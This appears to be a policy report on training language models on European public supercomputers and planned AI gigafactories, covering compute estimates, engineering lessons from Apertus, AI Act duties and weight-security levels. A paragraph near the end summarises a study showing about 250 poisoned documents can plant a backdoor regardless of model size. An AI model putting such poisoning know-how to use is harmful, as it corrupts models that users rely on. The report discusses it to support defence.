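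The tender would soften the effect a little further. Bidders must list the spare parts they will keep on site, and the operator's own staff must do critical maintenance in the EU, so people who can replace parts should already be there. But borrowing chips from another gigafactory might be slow because, according to the June slides, a consortium may use its chips only for its own site and cannot transfer them without agreement from EuroHPC JU and the other public buyers.

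An order on firmware, the software built into the hardware, could be more dangerous for model weights. The chips would run as before, but the operator might be unable to get a fix for a newly discovered flaw, and would then have to either close the site or leave its tenants exposed. European centres faced a milder version of this choice during the Linux flaws of 2026, when they could expect a fix within days. A long supply dispute could leave flaws unfixed for longer, making theft easier.

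EuroHPC JU expects each site to have a cloud and AI software stack under European control within the fourth year after it opens, using open-source programs as far as possible. A site that opened in January 2029 could therefore rely on foreign software until late 2032, for most of the period of public payments. For hardware, the tender only encourages bidders to consider European chips by the second phase, if these are mature and competitive enough. This is sensible, because a start-up would gain little from a European chip that trained its model much more slowly.

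A complete US ban on chip exports to Europe seems unlikely, since American companies would lose some of their largest foreign customers. Conditions on who may use the chips, or for what, are more plausible, and the gigafactory tender already provides for them. Under the June summary of the contract, any operator that buys American processors must guarantee compliance with US restrictions on their use, in line with an August 2025 trade statement by the EU and the United States. The final specifications also award points for complying with export controls.

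The US conditions on the chips are in tension with the promise of a site immune from foreign interference. The two are compatible if the promise covers a tenant's data and the conditions cover only the chips, but a tenant needs both data and chips to train a model. If the US government barred certain nationalities from using the newest US chips, or required a licence for very large training runs, a European operator might have to turn a customer away under its own European contract. Before committing to a long run, a start-up should ask which US conditions came with the chips and whether the operator must tell it when they change.

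## Models already trained on public supercomputers

Research groups and companies have trained language models on Europe's existing public supercomputers. The best documented is Apertus, a Swiss model with 70 billion parameters released in September 2025.

### Apertus on the Swiss machine Alps

The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) runs Alps, Switzerland's national supercomputer. Neither EuroHPC JU nor AIRR awards time on it, but it is the closest precedent for a large run on their machines because it uses the same type of GH200 chip as JUPITER and Isambard-AI and also serves many scientific projects at once. Alps has 10,752 of these chips, about twice as many as Isambard-AI and a little under half as many as JUPITER. HPE built both Alps and Isambard-AI around its Slingshot network.

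*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how a group led by the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich trained a model on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) from more than 1,800 languages. The run used between 2,048 and 4,096 chips at a time and about 6 million GPU-hours, more than four times the largest award in AIRR's open access call. Its total compute was 6.74×10^24 FLOP, about a fifteenth of the 10^26 at which frontier scale begins. Each GPU-hour therefore supplied about 1.1×10^18 FLOP, a figure that can help estimate the compute of other runs on similar chips.

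The 6 million GPU-hours leave out failures, downtime and early performance problems. The team has not published a total for this lost time, but its other figures allow an estimate. At the measured speed of 723 tokens per second per chip, 15 trillion tokens take 59 days on 4,096 chips. Hernández-Cano and colleagues think 90 days is realistic, which allows about a third of the time for overheads. A 90-day run uses 8.8 million GPU-hours. A company that requested only 6 million would run out with about a third of the training left.

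The team expected Alps to run for a few hours between failures. Meta had a failure about every three hours when it trained Llama 3 on four times as many chips, so Alps was probably less reliable per chip.

To limit the work lost to failures, the training program saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes at full speed. The team chose this interval with the Young–Daly formula, which gives the best interval as the square root of 2 × (time to save a checkpoint) × (average time between failures). A failure would destroy 12 minutes of work on average, which is only 5 per cent of the training time even with a failure every four hours. Most of the overhead must therefore have other causes, such as restarts and slow storage.

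### What the engineers had to fix

Training speed varied widely in early runs, even when the model and its settings stayed the same. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026), who include CSCS engineers, report in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* that the 63 terabytes of training text were on a file system shared with other projects, whose jobs slowed the training down. CSCS moved the text to faster solid-state storage, which made the speed much steadier.

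Storage problems returned when the team trained a smaller version of Apertus with 8 billion weights. A smaller model processes text faster, so training it reads more data from disk each second, even on fewer chips. This matters for start-ups, many of which will train models closer to 8 billion weights than to 70 billion.

The GH200 also caused training jobs to run out of memory. It combines CPU and GPU memory into one pool, and Linux sometimes kept copies of recently read files in the GPU's part, where a bug prevented the system from moving them out. As a stopgap, CSCS cleared these copies before each job and used a node only if at least 90 per cent of its GPU memory was free. Nvidia has since fixed the bug in a newer driver, which should spare users of JUPITER and Isambard-AI the same problem.

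Another flaw, in the Linux kernel, often crashed nodes during long jobs. A fix had existed since 2022, but the newest kernel that CSCS had approved for Alps still lacked it in 2025, so engineers had to write a workaround. CSCS could also postpone critical updates on the nodes training Apertus while installing them elsewhere on the machine. Postponing updates keeps a long run stable but may leave known security flaws open until the run ends. The risk was small for Apertus because its makers intended to give the model away. A company with secret weights should agree in advance which updates the host may delay.

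Some faults rarely appear in small tests. During the final refinement of the model, programs on the same node sometimes chose the same network port and crashed. The chance of this was about 0.6 per cent at small scale, but Coles and colleagues report roughly 78 per cent on 256 nodes. A 0.6 per cent chance would give a similar figure if it applied to each node separately (1 − 0.994^256, or about 79 per cent). A bug in Nvidia's software also crashed almost every large job at the start, though smaller jobs usually ran.

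Preparing the text also overloaded the shared storage, making it less available to the machine's other users. When researchers checked websites' current rules on AI crawlers from inside CSCS, the traffic looked so much like an attack that internet providers raised the alarm. If they had blocked CSCS's addresses, other projects would have lost access to outside services they needed.

Solving these problems took many specialists. Four of the engineering paper's authors work for Nvidia or HPE. CSCS staff rewrote one component of the model so that it would run, then made it about 20 per cent faster. They also gave Apertus its own queue, spare nodes to replace broken ones, and extra chips when deadlines approached. Apertus was a national flagship project, and a start-up with an ordinary award can't expect the same support.

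### Models from EuroHPC machines

The EuroHPC models with published figures are much smaller than Apertus.

| Model | Machine | Chips | Tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Alps | 2,048 to 4,096 GH200s | 15 trillion | 6.7×10^24 FLOP |
| Prelude 9B | Leonardo | 1,024 A100s | 10 trillion | 5.4×10^23 FLOP |
| EuroLLM-22B | MareNostrum 5 | 400 H100s | 4 trillion | 5.3×10^23 FLOP |
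| EuroLLM-9B | MareNostrum 5 | 400 H100s | 4 trillion | 2.2×10^23 FLOP |

The number in each name is the model's size in billions of weights. The last three compute figures are estimates from a common rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. For Apertus, the rule gives 6.3×10^24 operations, close to the team's own figure. The developers of all four models published the weights.

The EuroLLM team trained its 9-billion-weight model with an Extreme Scale access award. It used the same number of chips for the 22-billion-weight version. At Apertus's speed per chip, the larger model would take about 470,000 GPU-hours, or 49 days on 400 chips. A start-up with a 500,000 GPU-hour award could therefore train such a model if it lost little time to failures. EuroLLM's next award is for 2 million GPU-hours on JUPITER, where the team plans to add speech, images and video, according to the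 University of Edinburgh.

Prelude 9B, released in 2026, is the first official model from OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 research institutions, companies and supercomputing centres. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* describes the model as a base model, which predicts text but has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. The consortium published the weights, intermediate checkpoints, training data, code and logs. Lupa.cz's *Evropa má vlastní AI model, vývoj vedli Češi. Je otevřený a zdarma* puts the whole project's budget at about 860 million Czech crowns (roughly €35 million).

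Prelude is a modest result for a project with so much computing time, though a larger model is due to follow. In December 2025, OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced an award of over 10 million GPU-hours on LUMI, Leonardo, JUPITER and MareNostrum 5, probably several times what Prelude needed. But the hours are split across four machines with different chips, so the consortium cannot easily combine them in one large run. It has copied its datasets to several of the machines and built software that works across them. In OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026), project leader Jan Hajič still called securing more compute for the final models a significant challenge.

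Companies have also used these machines to train models they gave away. The French cloud company OVHcloud trained Olala mini, which has 7 billion weights, on JUPITER, MeluXina in Luxembourg and the French machine Jean Zay, according to ITPro's *OVHcloud launches European-trained open source AI model*. The search engine Qwant already uses the model. OVHcloud's chief executive, Octave Klaba, explained that the company could not rely on other laboratories to keep releasing their models for free.

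### EU competitions for large models

The EU also awards computing time through competitions for companies that want to train large models. One of these, the Large AI Grand Challenge, was open to start-ups and smaller firms from November 2023 to February 2024. Slator's *Lingua Custodia, Unbabel, Tilde, Textgain Win EC’s Large AI Grand Challenge* names four winners, and CORDIS, the EU's research news service, also lists Multiverse Computing. Each winner had 12 months to train a model with at least 30 billion weights on a European supercomputer.

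Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, used LUMI to train TildeOpen, a model with the 30 billion weights the competition required. Many of the model's 34 languages have little text available, so Tilde repeated text from the smaller languages and alternated between periods when all languages had equal shares of the training text and periods when they had their natural shares (*TildeOpen LLM*, 2026). According to LUMI, Tilde published the weights under a licence that allows anyone to use and adapt them.

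Lingua Custodia, now called Dragon LLM, used Leonardo and JUPITER to develop a new model design. The European Commission's *Commission supports breakthrough European AI architecture developed on EuroHPC supercomputers* reports that the design matches leading models with a third of the computing power. That would be very valuable to a company with a fixed number of GPU-hours, but the comparison comes from the project's sponsor and needs independent testing.

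The successor competition, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge of 2026, required a model of more than 400 billion weights. According to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”*, applicants had to have already developed models with over 100 billion weights. This requirement ruled out most start-ups. On 19 June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The consortium will make its model openly available in all 24 official EU languages.

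The computing prize is small for a model of that size. If it comes to the 12.6 million GPU-hours estimated earlier, it would supply about 1.4×10^25 FLOP at Apertus's rate, and less on older chips. Training a conventional model, which uses all its weights for every token, would take 3.6×10^25 FLOP with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens. EUROPA will probably have to build a mixture-of-experts model, which needs less computing because it uses only some of its weights for each token. EuroHPC JU (2026) recommended this design when it launched the competition.

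### Company models on Isambard-AI

Cosine, the British start-up with 500,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, is using them for a model called Lumen Sovereign, which it has not released. In June and July 2026, it aimed to finish the model by the end of the year, as Cosine (2026) confirmed in a request for public comments. By mid-November, Cosine's *Sovereign AI you control* gave the first quarter of 2027 as the date for two versions, with 200 billion and 1 trillion weights.

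Cosine describes Lumen Sovereign as Britain's first sovereign frontier model. At the rate Apertus achieved, Cosine's computing award would provide about 5.6×10^23 FLOP, which is less than 1 per cent of the frontier threshold and about as much as EuroLLM-22B used. The model could still be very good at narrow tasks. Cosine's *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026) assigns a third of the computing to complex software engineering and the rest to other specialised work, such as cybersecurity testing and money-laundering investigations.

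It is unclear how much of its model Cosine is training from scratch. Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain's first sovereign frontier model* (2026) reports that the company will not adapt an existing open-source checkpoint. Cosine's own plan is to enlarge a "known-good" mixture-of-experts design through "continual pre-training", then restore its ability to follow instructions. These steps normally start from a trained model. Both accounts could be true if Cosine is starting from a model of its own. A customer that wants a fully British model would need to ask where the initial weights came from.

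Prima Mente, another Sovereign AI company, has trained Pleiades 2, a model with 100 billion weights for studying Alzheimer's disease. The company had access to 1 million GPU-hours, and the University of Bristol reports that the model used 80 trillion tokens of five types of data. Training a conventional model of that size on 80 trillion tokens would take over 40 times as much computing as 1 million GPU-hours provide at Apertus's speed. Either Pleiades 2 uses only a small part of its weights at a time, or 80 trillion is the size of the data collection, not the amount used for training. The university does not say whether Prima Mente will publish the weights.

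Academic groups train language models on Isambard-AI too. UK-LLM, a project at University College London, has used over 500,000 GPU-hours on models for Welsh, Irish, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish. The university's account describes the work as a foundation that others can build on but does not mention releasing the weights.

### Published weights and secret ones

The published models do not show whether a secret model would be safe on a public supercomputer. Anyone who stole Apertus during training would have had it only a few months early, because its makers later released the model and many unfinished versions of it. The training program would have saved the model more than 3,500 times, at one checkpoint every 250 steps. The weights alone take up about 150 gigabytes. A company training a secret model would have had to protect or delete every copy.

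Pleiades 2 and Lumen Sovereign are better tests because both companies have commercial reasons to keep their weights private. Prima Mente works with 20 National Health Service (NHS) trusts, and the University of Bristol reports that British computing was critical to the project because patient data is so sensitive. A cancer research team at King's College London has also used Isambard-AI to train on patient data. So some holders of very sensitive data have accepted its protections. But the University of Bristol emphasises that the data stayed in the UK, which concerns sovereignty more than theft, and does not describe any extra protection for the weights.

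Cosine's public statements are mostly about protecting its customers' secrets. Customers can run the model on their own servers, without an internet connection, so their code never has to leave the building. But this puts a copy of the weights in each customer's building, and Cosine has to rely on the customer to protect it. During training, the security of the weights depends on BriCS and Cosine. According to Tarre, Cosine has raised only $8 million. It would struggle to pay for the kind of security team that RAND's SL3 requires.

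An intruder could also change a model without stealing it. In the AI Security Institute's data-poisoning study on Isambard-AI, about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger. The number hardly depended on model size. Anyone able to write to a developer's training files could add that many documents to a collection of billions without noticeably changing its size. Developers should therefore check their data against a list of digital fingerprints stored outside the supercomputer.

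### Queues, time limits, chips and staff

Waiting is the most common problem. The University of Bristol reports that every call for time on Isambard-AI has attracted more requests than it could meet. Projects that are granted time may still have to wait, because others can take priority. At times, other urgent work, some of it for the Gordon Bell Prize in supercomputing, occupied most of Alps, and CSCS could guarantee Apertus only enough chips to keep making progress. A storm also interrupted the machine's cooling, which uses water from Lake Lugano. Coles and colleagues advise planners of large runs to allow for such delays.

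Time limits on jobs are easier to manage. CSCS extended its limit to 48 hours for Apertus, twice the maximum on Isambard-AI. Once a job was running properly, it queued the next one, and a setting prevented two copies from running at once. A few minutes before the limit, the scheduler sent a signal that made the program save a checkpoint and stop. This works well if the next job can start immediately, which is why Apertus had its own queue. If a company's 24-hour jobs each had to wait six hours, its training would take 25 per cent longer.

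The chips also vary more than those on a commercial cloud. Leonardo's A100s are a generation older than the H100, the GH200 had the memory faults described above, and LUMI runs on AMD chips. OpenEuroLLM had help with LUMI because its co-leader, AMD Silo AI, is part of AMD. TildeOpen shows that a small company can train a large model there too.

Support staff may be the hardest resource to find. Training Apertus required people who understood everything from the model's code to the network drivers, and even they needed help from the manufacturers. During preparation for the model's final refinement, one software build could take eight to ten hours, so each small correction could take a working day.

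CSCS is turning some of this experience into tools that anyone on its machine can use. One tests the nodes just before a job starts and cancels the job if any look faulty. Another gives less experienced users a simple score for how fully their program uses the chips. Such tools would help companies on EuroHPC and AIRR machines more than a few extra training courses would, because they prevent mistakes that waste thousands of GPU-hours.

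### Why Mistral built its own capacity

Mistral, the best-known French AI developer, has moved from rented and public machines towards its own. When it published the weights of its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023, it thanked the American cloud company CoreWeave and the operators of Leonardo. In June 2025 it announced Mistral Compute, a cloud service with 18,000 of Nvidia's then-newest chips in a data centre south of Paris.

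Mistral presented the service as a way for governments and companies to use AI without depending on American or Chinese cloud providers. Its stated reasons concern sovereignty and customers, not the security of public supercomputers. A public award of computing time would not have met its needs anyway, because Mistral has to run its models for customers every day and EuroHPC's free hours probably do not cover that. With its own data centre, Mistral can also decide when a training run starts and who can log in.

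OVHcloud already owned data centres and sold computing to others, but it trained Olala mini on public supercomputers. It intended to publish the model, so it had little to lose if someone copied the weights before release.

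## Public machines measured against a frontier training run

Apertus, the largest model with published figures from a shared European supercomputer, used about a fifteenth of the compute at which frontier scale begins. Its developers had only part of the Swiss machine, so a larger share or a larger machine could train something bigger. A short formula gives the limit for any award or machine:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed of one chip × share of that peak achieved

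An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual precision for training. No chip sustains that rate, because it has to wait for data from its memory and from other chips. If a training program achieves 40 per cent of the peak, one GPU-hour supplies 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4, or about 1.4×10^18 FLOP. The same conversion applies to the GH200 chips in JUPITER and Isambard-AI, which have the same arithmetic speed as an H100.

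### What the awards and machines can supply

The table applies the formula to two awards and to three whole machines running for 90 days with no other users.

| Award or machine | GPU-hours | 16-bit, 40% of peak | 16-bit, 20% of peak | 8-bit, 30% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Fast Lane award | 50,000 | 7.2×10^22 | 3.6×10^22 | 1.1×10^23 |
| Largest Sovereign AI award | 1 million | 1.4×10^24 | 7.2×10^23 | 2.2×10^24 |
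| All of Isambard-AI | 11.8 million | 1.7×10^25 | 8.5×10^24 | 2.5×10^25 |
| All of JUPITER | 51.8 million | 7.5×10^25 | 3.7×10^25 | 1.1×10^26 |
| Gigafactory with 100,000 H100-equivalents | 216 million | 3.1×10^26 | 1.6×10^26 | 4.7×10^26 |

Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) gives estimates of 2.6×10^24 operations for training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 2.1×10^25 for GPT-4. The largest Sovereign AI award therefore supplies about half the compute used for GPT-3.5 in 2022, and all of Isambard-AI, running for three months, would supply slightly less than was used for GPT-4. A developer using either today would get a much better model than OpenAI did, because training methods have improved.

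The 40 per cent column is optimistic. Apertus's 1.1×10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour is about 32 per cent of the GH200's peak, excluding the third of reserved time that its team allowed for failures and other overheads. Including that time lowers the share to about 21 per cent. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. The 20 per cent column is probably the safer guide for a start-up on its first large run.

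Eight-bit arithmetic has the opposite effect. It doubles an H100's peak, but some training steps still need more precise numbers and the faster chips are idle more of the time, so the last column uses an assumed 30 per cent of the higher peak. The result is one and a half times the 16-bit figure, about the gain that Denain and Wu allow. Eight-bit training is also harder to keep stable, and only one model in their sample, MiniMax-M2, used it.

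Advertised speeds can be misleading. Alam and colleagues give Isambard-AI's performance as over 21 exaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, or almost 4×10^15 operations a second per chip. That is about twice what a GH200 can do in ordinary 8-bit work, apparently because the figure assumes a shortcut, rarely used in training programs, that skips zeros. Using 21 exaflops in the formula would overestimate the compute in a 16-bit run almost fourfold.

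### The largest runs in late 2026

Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, is the largest training run with a figure in Epoch AI's summary. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seems to have used about twice as much compute. Internazionale reports almost 10^27 operations for it, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes the same figure to the New York Times, so the two reports probably share one estimate.

The estimate fits what is known about the hardware. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describing the training run as the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs. The chips were Nvidia Blackwells, which are roughly two and a half times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. If 100,000 of them ran for 90 days at 40 per cent of peak speed, they would have supplied 7.8×10^26 FLOP. The length of the run is a guess, so this shows only that the estimate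 is plausible.

The next table shows how long each machine would take, at 40 per cent of peak, to complete training runs of three sizes. Colossus 2 is SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which Epoch AI projected would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026.

| Machine | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 53 days | 1.5 years | 14.5 years |
| JUPITER | 12 days | 4 months | 3.3 years |
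| Large gigafactory, phase 1 minimum | 7 days | 10 weeks | 2 years |
| Large gigafactory, phase 2 minimum | 3 days | 4 weeks | 9.5 months |
| Colossus 2 | 6 hours | 3 days | 4 weeks |

The middle column is the most encouraging for Europe. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, has said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, although the largest may have taken more. In theory, JUPITER could supply 10^26 FLOP in four months if no one else used it, but no access route offers anything close to the whole machine. The time available to industry on JUPITER provides about 4.5×10^25 FLOP a year, shared among every company in Europe.

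Training runs of 10^26 FLOP have also become more common. Epoch AI counts Grok 3, in February 2025, as the first model to pass that size, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

Even the second phase of a large gigafactory looks too small for a training run of 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that a run longer than about nine months is a poor use of resources, because chips and training methods improve so quickly that a developer would do better to wait and then train faster. The run would take the gigafactory 9.5 months, just over that limit, before any time lost to failures.

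### Company clusters

The record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, with about 700,000 H100-equivalents, held the record in March 2026. Meta's Prometheus passed it in May, and by November Epoch AI regarded Colossus 2 as the largest. New Carlisle still has more electrical power than Colossus 2, at 1,037 megawatts against 946 (Epoch AI, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026), but Colossus 2 gets more computing out of each megawatt.

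Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia is already about the size of a medium gigafactory. It has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and cost $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts its capacity at 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2. The comparison with a gigafactory is only approximate because Epoch AI and EuroHPC JU convert chips into H100-equivalents differently.

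A single site provides only part of the compute a leading company uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI owned or rented 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that SpaceX's AI division, the smallest of the five developers it covers, had 615,000. If all seven of Europe's gigafactories met their phase 2 minimums, together they would have 600,000, about as many as SpaceX's AI division had several years earlier.

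These totals include inference as well as training. Epoch AI warns that companies do not necessarily use a whole data centre for one training run, so comparing the size of a company's largest site with that of a gigafactory exaggerates the difference in what each could train. The GPT-6 Astra estimate is a better comparison because it is for an actual run.

### The frontier when the gigafactories open

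The first gigafactories will probably open around the end of 2028. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, as it has since 2020, the largest run will grow from almost 10^27 FLOP in 2026 to about 2.5×10^28 in 2028. If it grows four to six times a year, Epoch AI's range for past growth, the 2028 figure will be 1.6×10^28 to 3.6×10^28. In its first phase, a large site of the minimum size could supply 1.2×10^26 FLOP in 90 days, about 1/200 of the central projection.

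Growth could easily slow, because the money, electricity and chips it depends on may not arrive. If compute only doubled each year, the largest run at the end of 2028 would still be 4×10^27 FLOP, more than thirty times what the site could supply. Construction plans also suggest a wide gap. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, more than 90 times the minimum for a large gigafactory's first phase.

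EuroHPC JU requires a gigafactory to have three to four times as many advanced AI processors as JUPITER, Europe's most powerful AI Factory. That was a reasonable minimum for a building programme with limited money, but it stays fixed while frontier AI companies' clusters double every seven months.

The public share of a gigafactory is smaller still. At €2 per GPU-hour, the training services that public bodies buy at a large site equal about 2,700 H100-equivalents running continuously. A single start-up using all of them for 90 days would get 8.5×10^24 FLOP, less than half the compute used to train GPT-4.

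A company that wanted more time could buy it directly. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 69 million H100-hours, which would cost €139 million at the same price, a sum that a well-funded European developer could afford. A run of 10^27 FLOP would cost €1.4 billion, which is more than the EU has firmly committed to all seven sites.

### Experiments and reinforcement learning

The final training run accounts for the smaller part of the cost of developing a model. Engineers first test designs at small scale, generate training data with other models and train models they never release. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of the final runs for their released models. For two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they took the spending figures from stock market listing documents.

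| Company | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

These shares are uncertain, especially MiniMax's. About 40 per cent of its final-run total is an estimate for a single video model, and without MiniMax's video models its share falls to around 12 per cent. The figures also measure spending. Experiments use chips less efficiently than a final run, so they make up a smaller share of FLOP than of spending.

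If a start-up with an award of 1 million GPU-hours used the same share for its final run as MiniMax, it would have 226,000 hours for that run, or about 3.3×10^23 FLOP. At OpenAI's share, it would have 96,000 hours, or about 1.4×10^23 FLOP. Either way, the award would support a model roughly the size of EuroLLM-9B, the 9-billion-weight model in the previous section.

A small developer might need fewer experiments than OpenAI because it can copy what has worked elsewhere. Apertus and OpenEuroLLM, for instance, have published their methods and some of their mistakes. Denain and Wu tested this idea and found mixed evidence. MiniMax spent a smaller share of its money on experiments than OpenAI did, which supports the idea, but Z.ai, which is also behind the frontier, spent almost as large a share as OpenAI.

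Reinforcement learning needs a separate estimate of chip speed. In this later stage of training, a model attempts tasks and the program rewards successful attempts. Most of the time is spent generating the attempts one word fragment at a time, and the chips' arithmetic units are largely idle while they wait for data from memory. Denain and Wu assume in their main text that this stage achieves 5 to 20 per cent of peak speed, but in their appendix they assume 1 to 10 per cent. At 10 per cent, a GPU-hour supplies 3.6×10^17 FLOP, a quarter of the pretraining figure.

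This matters to companies such as Cosine, which want models that write software or carry out long tasks, because developers teach much of that through reinforcement learning. If a start-up spent 600,000 of its million hours on pretraining and 400,000 on reinforcement learning, the reinforcement learning would use 40 per cent of the award but supply only 14 per cent of the FLOP. The award would then look even smaller beside a frontier run, though those 400,000 hours might improve the product more than the pretraining did.

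Leading companies face the same trade-off. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI built GPT-5 by giving a smaller model as much of this later training as it could, because doing the same for a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have taken too much time or too many experiments. A European developer could sensibly focus on later training too, starting from a model that someone else has pretrained and released. This would save most of the compute, but the model would not be entirely the developer's own.

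### The AI Act's threshold

Under the EU AI Act, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute.

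At 40 per cent of peak, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million GPU-hours. The largest award under Britain's open access call is 1.4 million GPU-hours, a fifth of that. Even the most a company could use on MareNostrum 5 in a year, about 4.07 million, is less than 60 per cent. An ordinary award therefore leaves a company well below the 10^25 FLOP threshold unless it starts from someone else's model. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies a systemic-risk model takes on the duties of its developer if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. A third of 10^25 FLOP is about 2.3 million GPU-hours, so an award of a million would not reach that limit either.

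EUROPA, the consortium that won the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, is the most likely to exceed the threshold on a public machine. Its prize might supply about 1.4×10^25 FLOP if it trains at the rate Apertus achieved.

Outsiders may not be able to tell when a company has crossed it. Epoch AI has had to estimate some models' compute from benchmark scores because their developers published too little.

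Developers of models above the threshold must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of its large pretraining run, so the security duty applies while the weights are still on the host's machine. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

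The Act does not define "adequate". It applies to British companies that put their models on the EU market, but it does not cover models sold only in Britain.

### What the Code of Practice requires

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. A company that signs its safety and security chapter must set a security goal that names the kinds of attacker its protections are meant to stop. These must include insiders, as well as outside attackers who do not work for a state. An earlier draft made RAND's SL3 the minimum. The final text doesn't name a level, but its list of attackers is close to RAND's description of SL3.

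The Code also lists specific measures, which a company can replace with others that achieve the same aim. On a public supercomputer, most of the listed measures need the host's cooperation.

| Measure in the Code | Who can carry it out on a public machine |
|---|---|
| Keep a register of every stored copy of the weights | The developer for its own files, the host for backups |
| Encrypt stored and transmitted weights | The developer for checkpoints, the host for the internal network |
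| Use confidential computing where appropriate | The host, if its chips allow it |
| Check the backgrounds of people who could reach the weights | Each for its own staff |
| Require multi-factor login and review access at least every six months | Mostly the host |
| Limit who can enter the data centre | The host |
| Commission outside security reviews | Both |

The Act makes the developer answerable for all of this because the developer puts the model on the market. A host that only rents out chips isn't the model's provider. It may have duties under NIS2, but those concern its services in general, not a particular tenant's weights. The developer therefore has to obtain the missing measures by contract, from hosts whose standard terms offer very little.

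A signatory must send the authorities a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. Isambard-AI's main access terms do not oblige the university to tell a developer about such a theft. A developer that never found out would not break the five-day rule, but it could hardly claim that its protection was adequate.

The Code's security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The best open-weight models in late 2026 are only months behind the leading closed ones, so a general-purpose model trained on a European supercomputer with barely more than 10^25 FLOP would probably be exempt. The commitment also ends when a developer publishes the weights, as EUROPA plans to do.

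The exemption makes sense for limiting public danger, since a thief who steals such a model gains only what is already available for free, but it does little to protect the developer's own interests. Pleiades 2, Prima Mente's model for studying Alzheimer's disease, might be worse than a free model at most tasks and still be worth stealing for what it has learned from patient data.

### Where the machines stand on RAND's scale

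No host discussed here has published a RAND level for its machine. The levels in this table are inferred from the controls that hosts and EuroHPC JU have described, and undisclosed protections could raise them.

| System | Published controls | Inferred level | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Factory machines | Two-factor login, short-lived certificates or limits on network addresses, depending on the host | SL1 and parts of SL2 | Shared file systems, commonly unencrypted |
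| Isambard-AI | 12-hour certificates, a separate network for administrators, outside monitoring at all hours | SL2 and parts of SL3 | Incomplete encryption, no published insider programme |
| Gigafactories | ISO 27001 as a minimum, with points for stronger measures | About SL2 if built to the minimum | No stated class of attacker |

Zenith is missing because Cambridge does not appear to have published a comparable account of its security.

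The hosts in the first row differ a lot. Leonardo might qualify for a full SL2 because it uses short-lived certificates, and MareNostrum 5 might because it blocks outgoing connections. The number of users who share each system limits the rating of the whole group.

Isambard-AI has the strongest published design, but its builders did not aim for maximum security. Alam and colleagues describe the time between required logins as a balance between security, availability, usability and cost. That is a sensible policy for a national research machine with 4,000 users, but a developer expecting industrial spies would probably give security more weight.

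The gigafactory row is the least certain because it is based on a set of requirements rather than an actual facility. A consortium that adopted everything on EuroHPC JU's list, including confidential computing and isolated areas, would have several parts of SL4, but one that barely met the minimum score might be no better protected than an existing AI Factory. EuroHPC JU also requires the sites to offer "scalable, multi-tenant, cloud-native services", so customers will share the infrastructure.

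### What higher levels would add

SL3 would change how people work on a shared machine. Users of a supercomputer can normally open, copy and download any file in their own project, including model weights. At SL3, engineers could reach the weights only through software that hinders copying. They could start a training job, read its error messages and test the model, but not download a checkpoint. The host would need a programme against insider threats, which might include background checks and a rule that no administrator can open a tenant's files alone. It would also have to hire an elite outside team to try to break in.

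None of this requires new chips, but it would frustrate engineers. The Apertus team relied on specialists from CSCS, Nvidia and HPE to examine failing jobs closely. Under SL3, each specialist would need to be vetted or work without seeing the weights.

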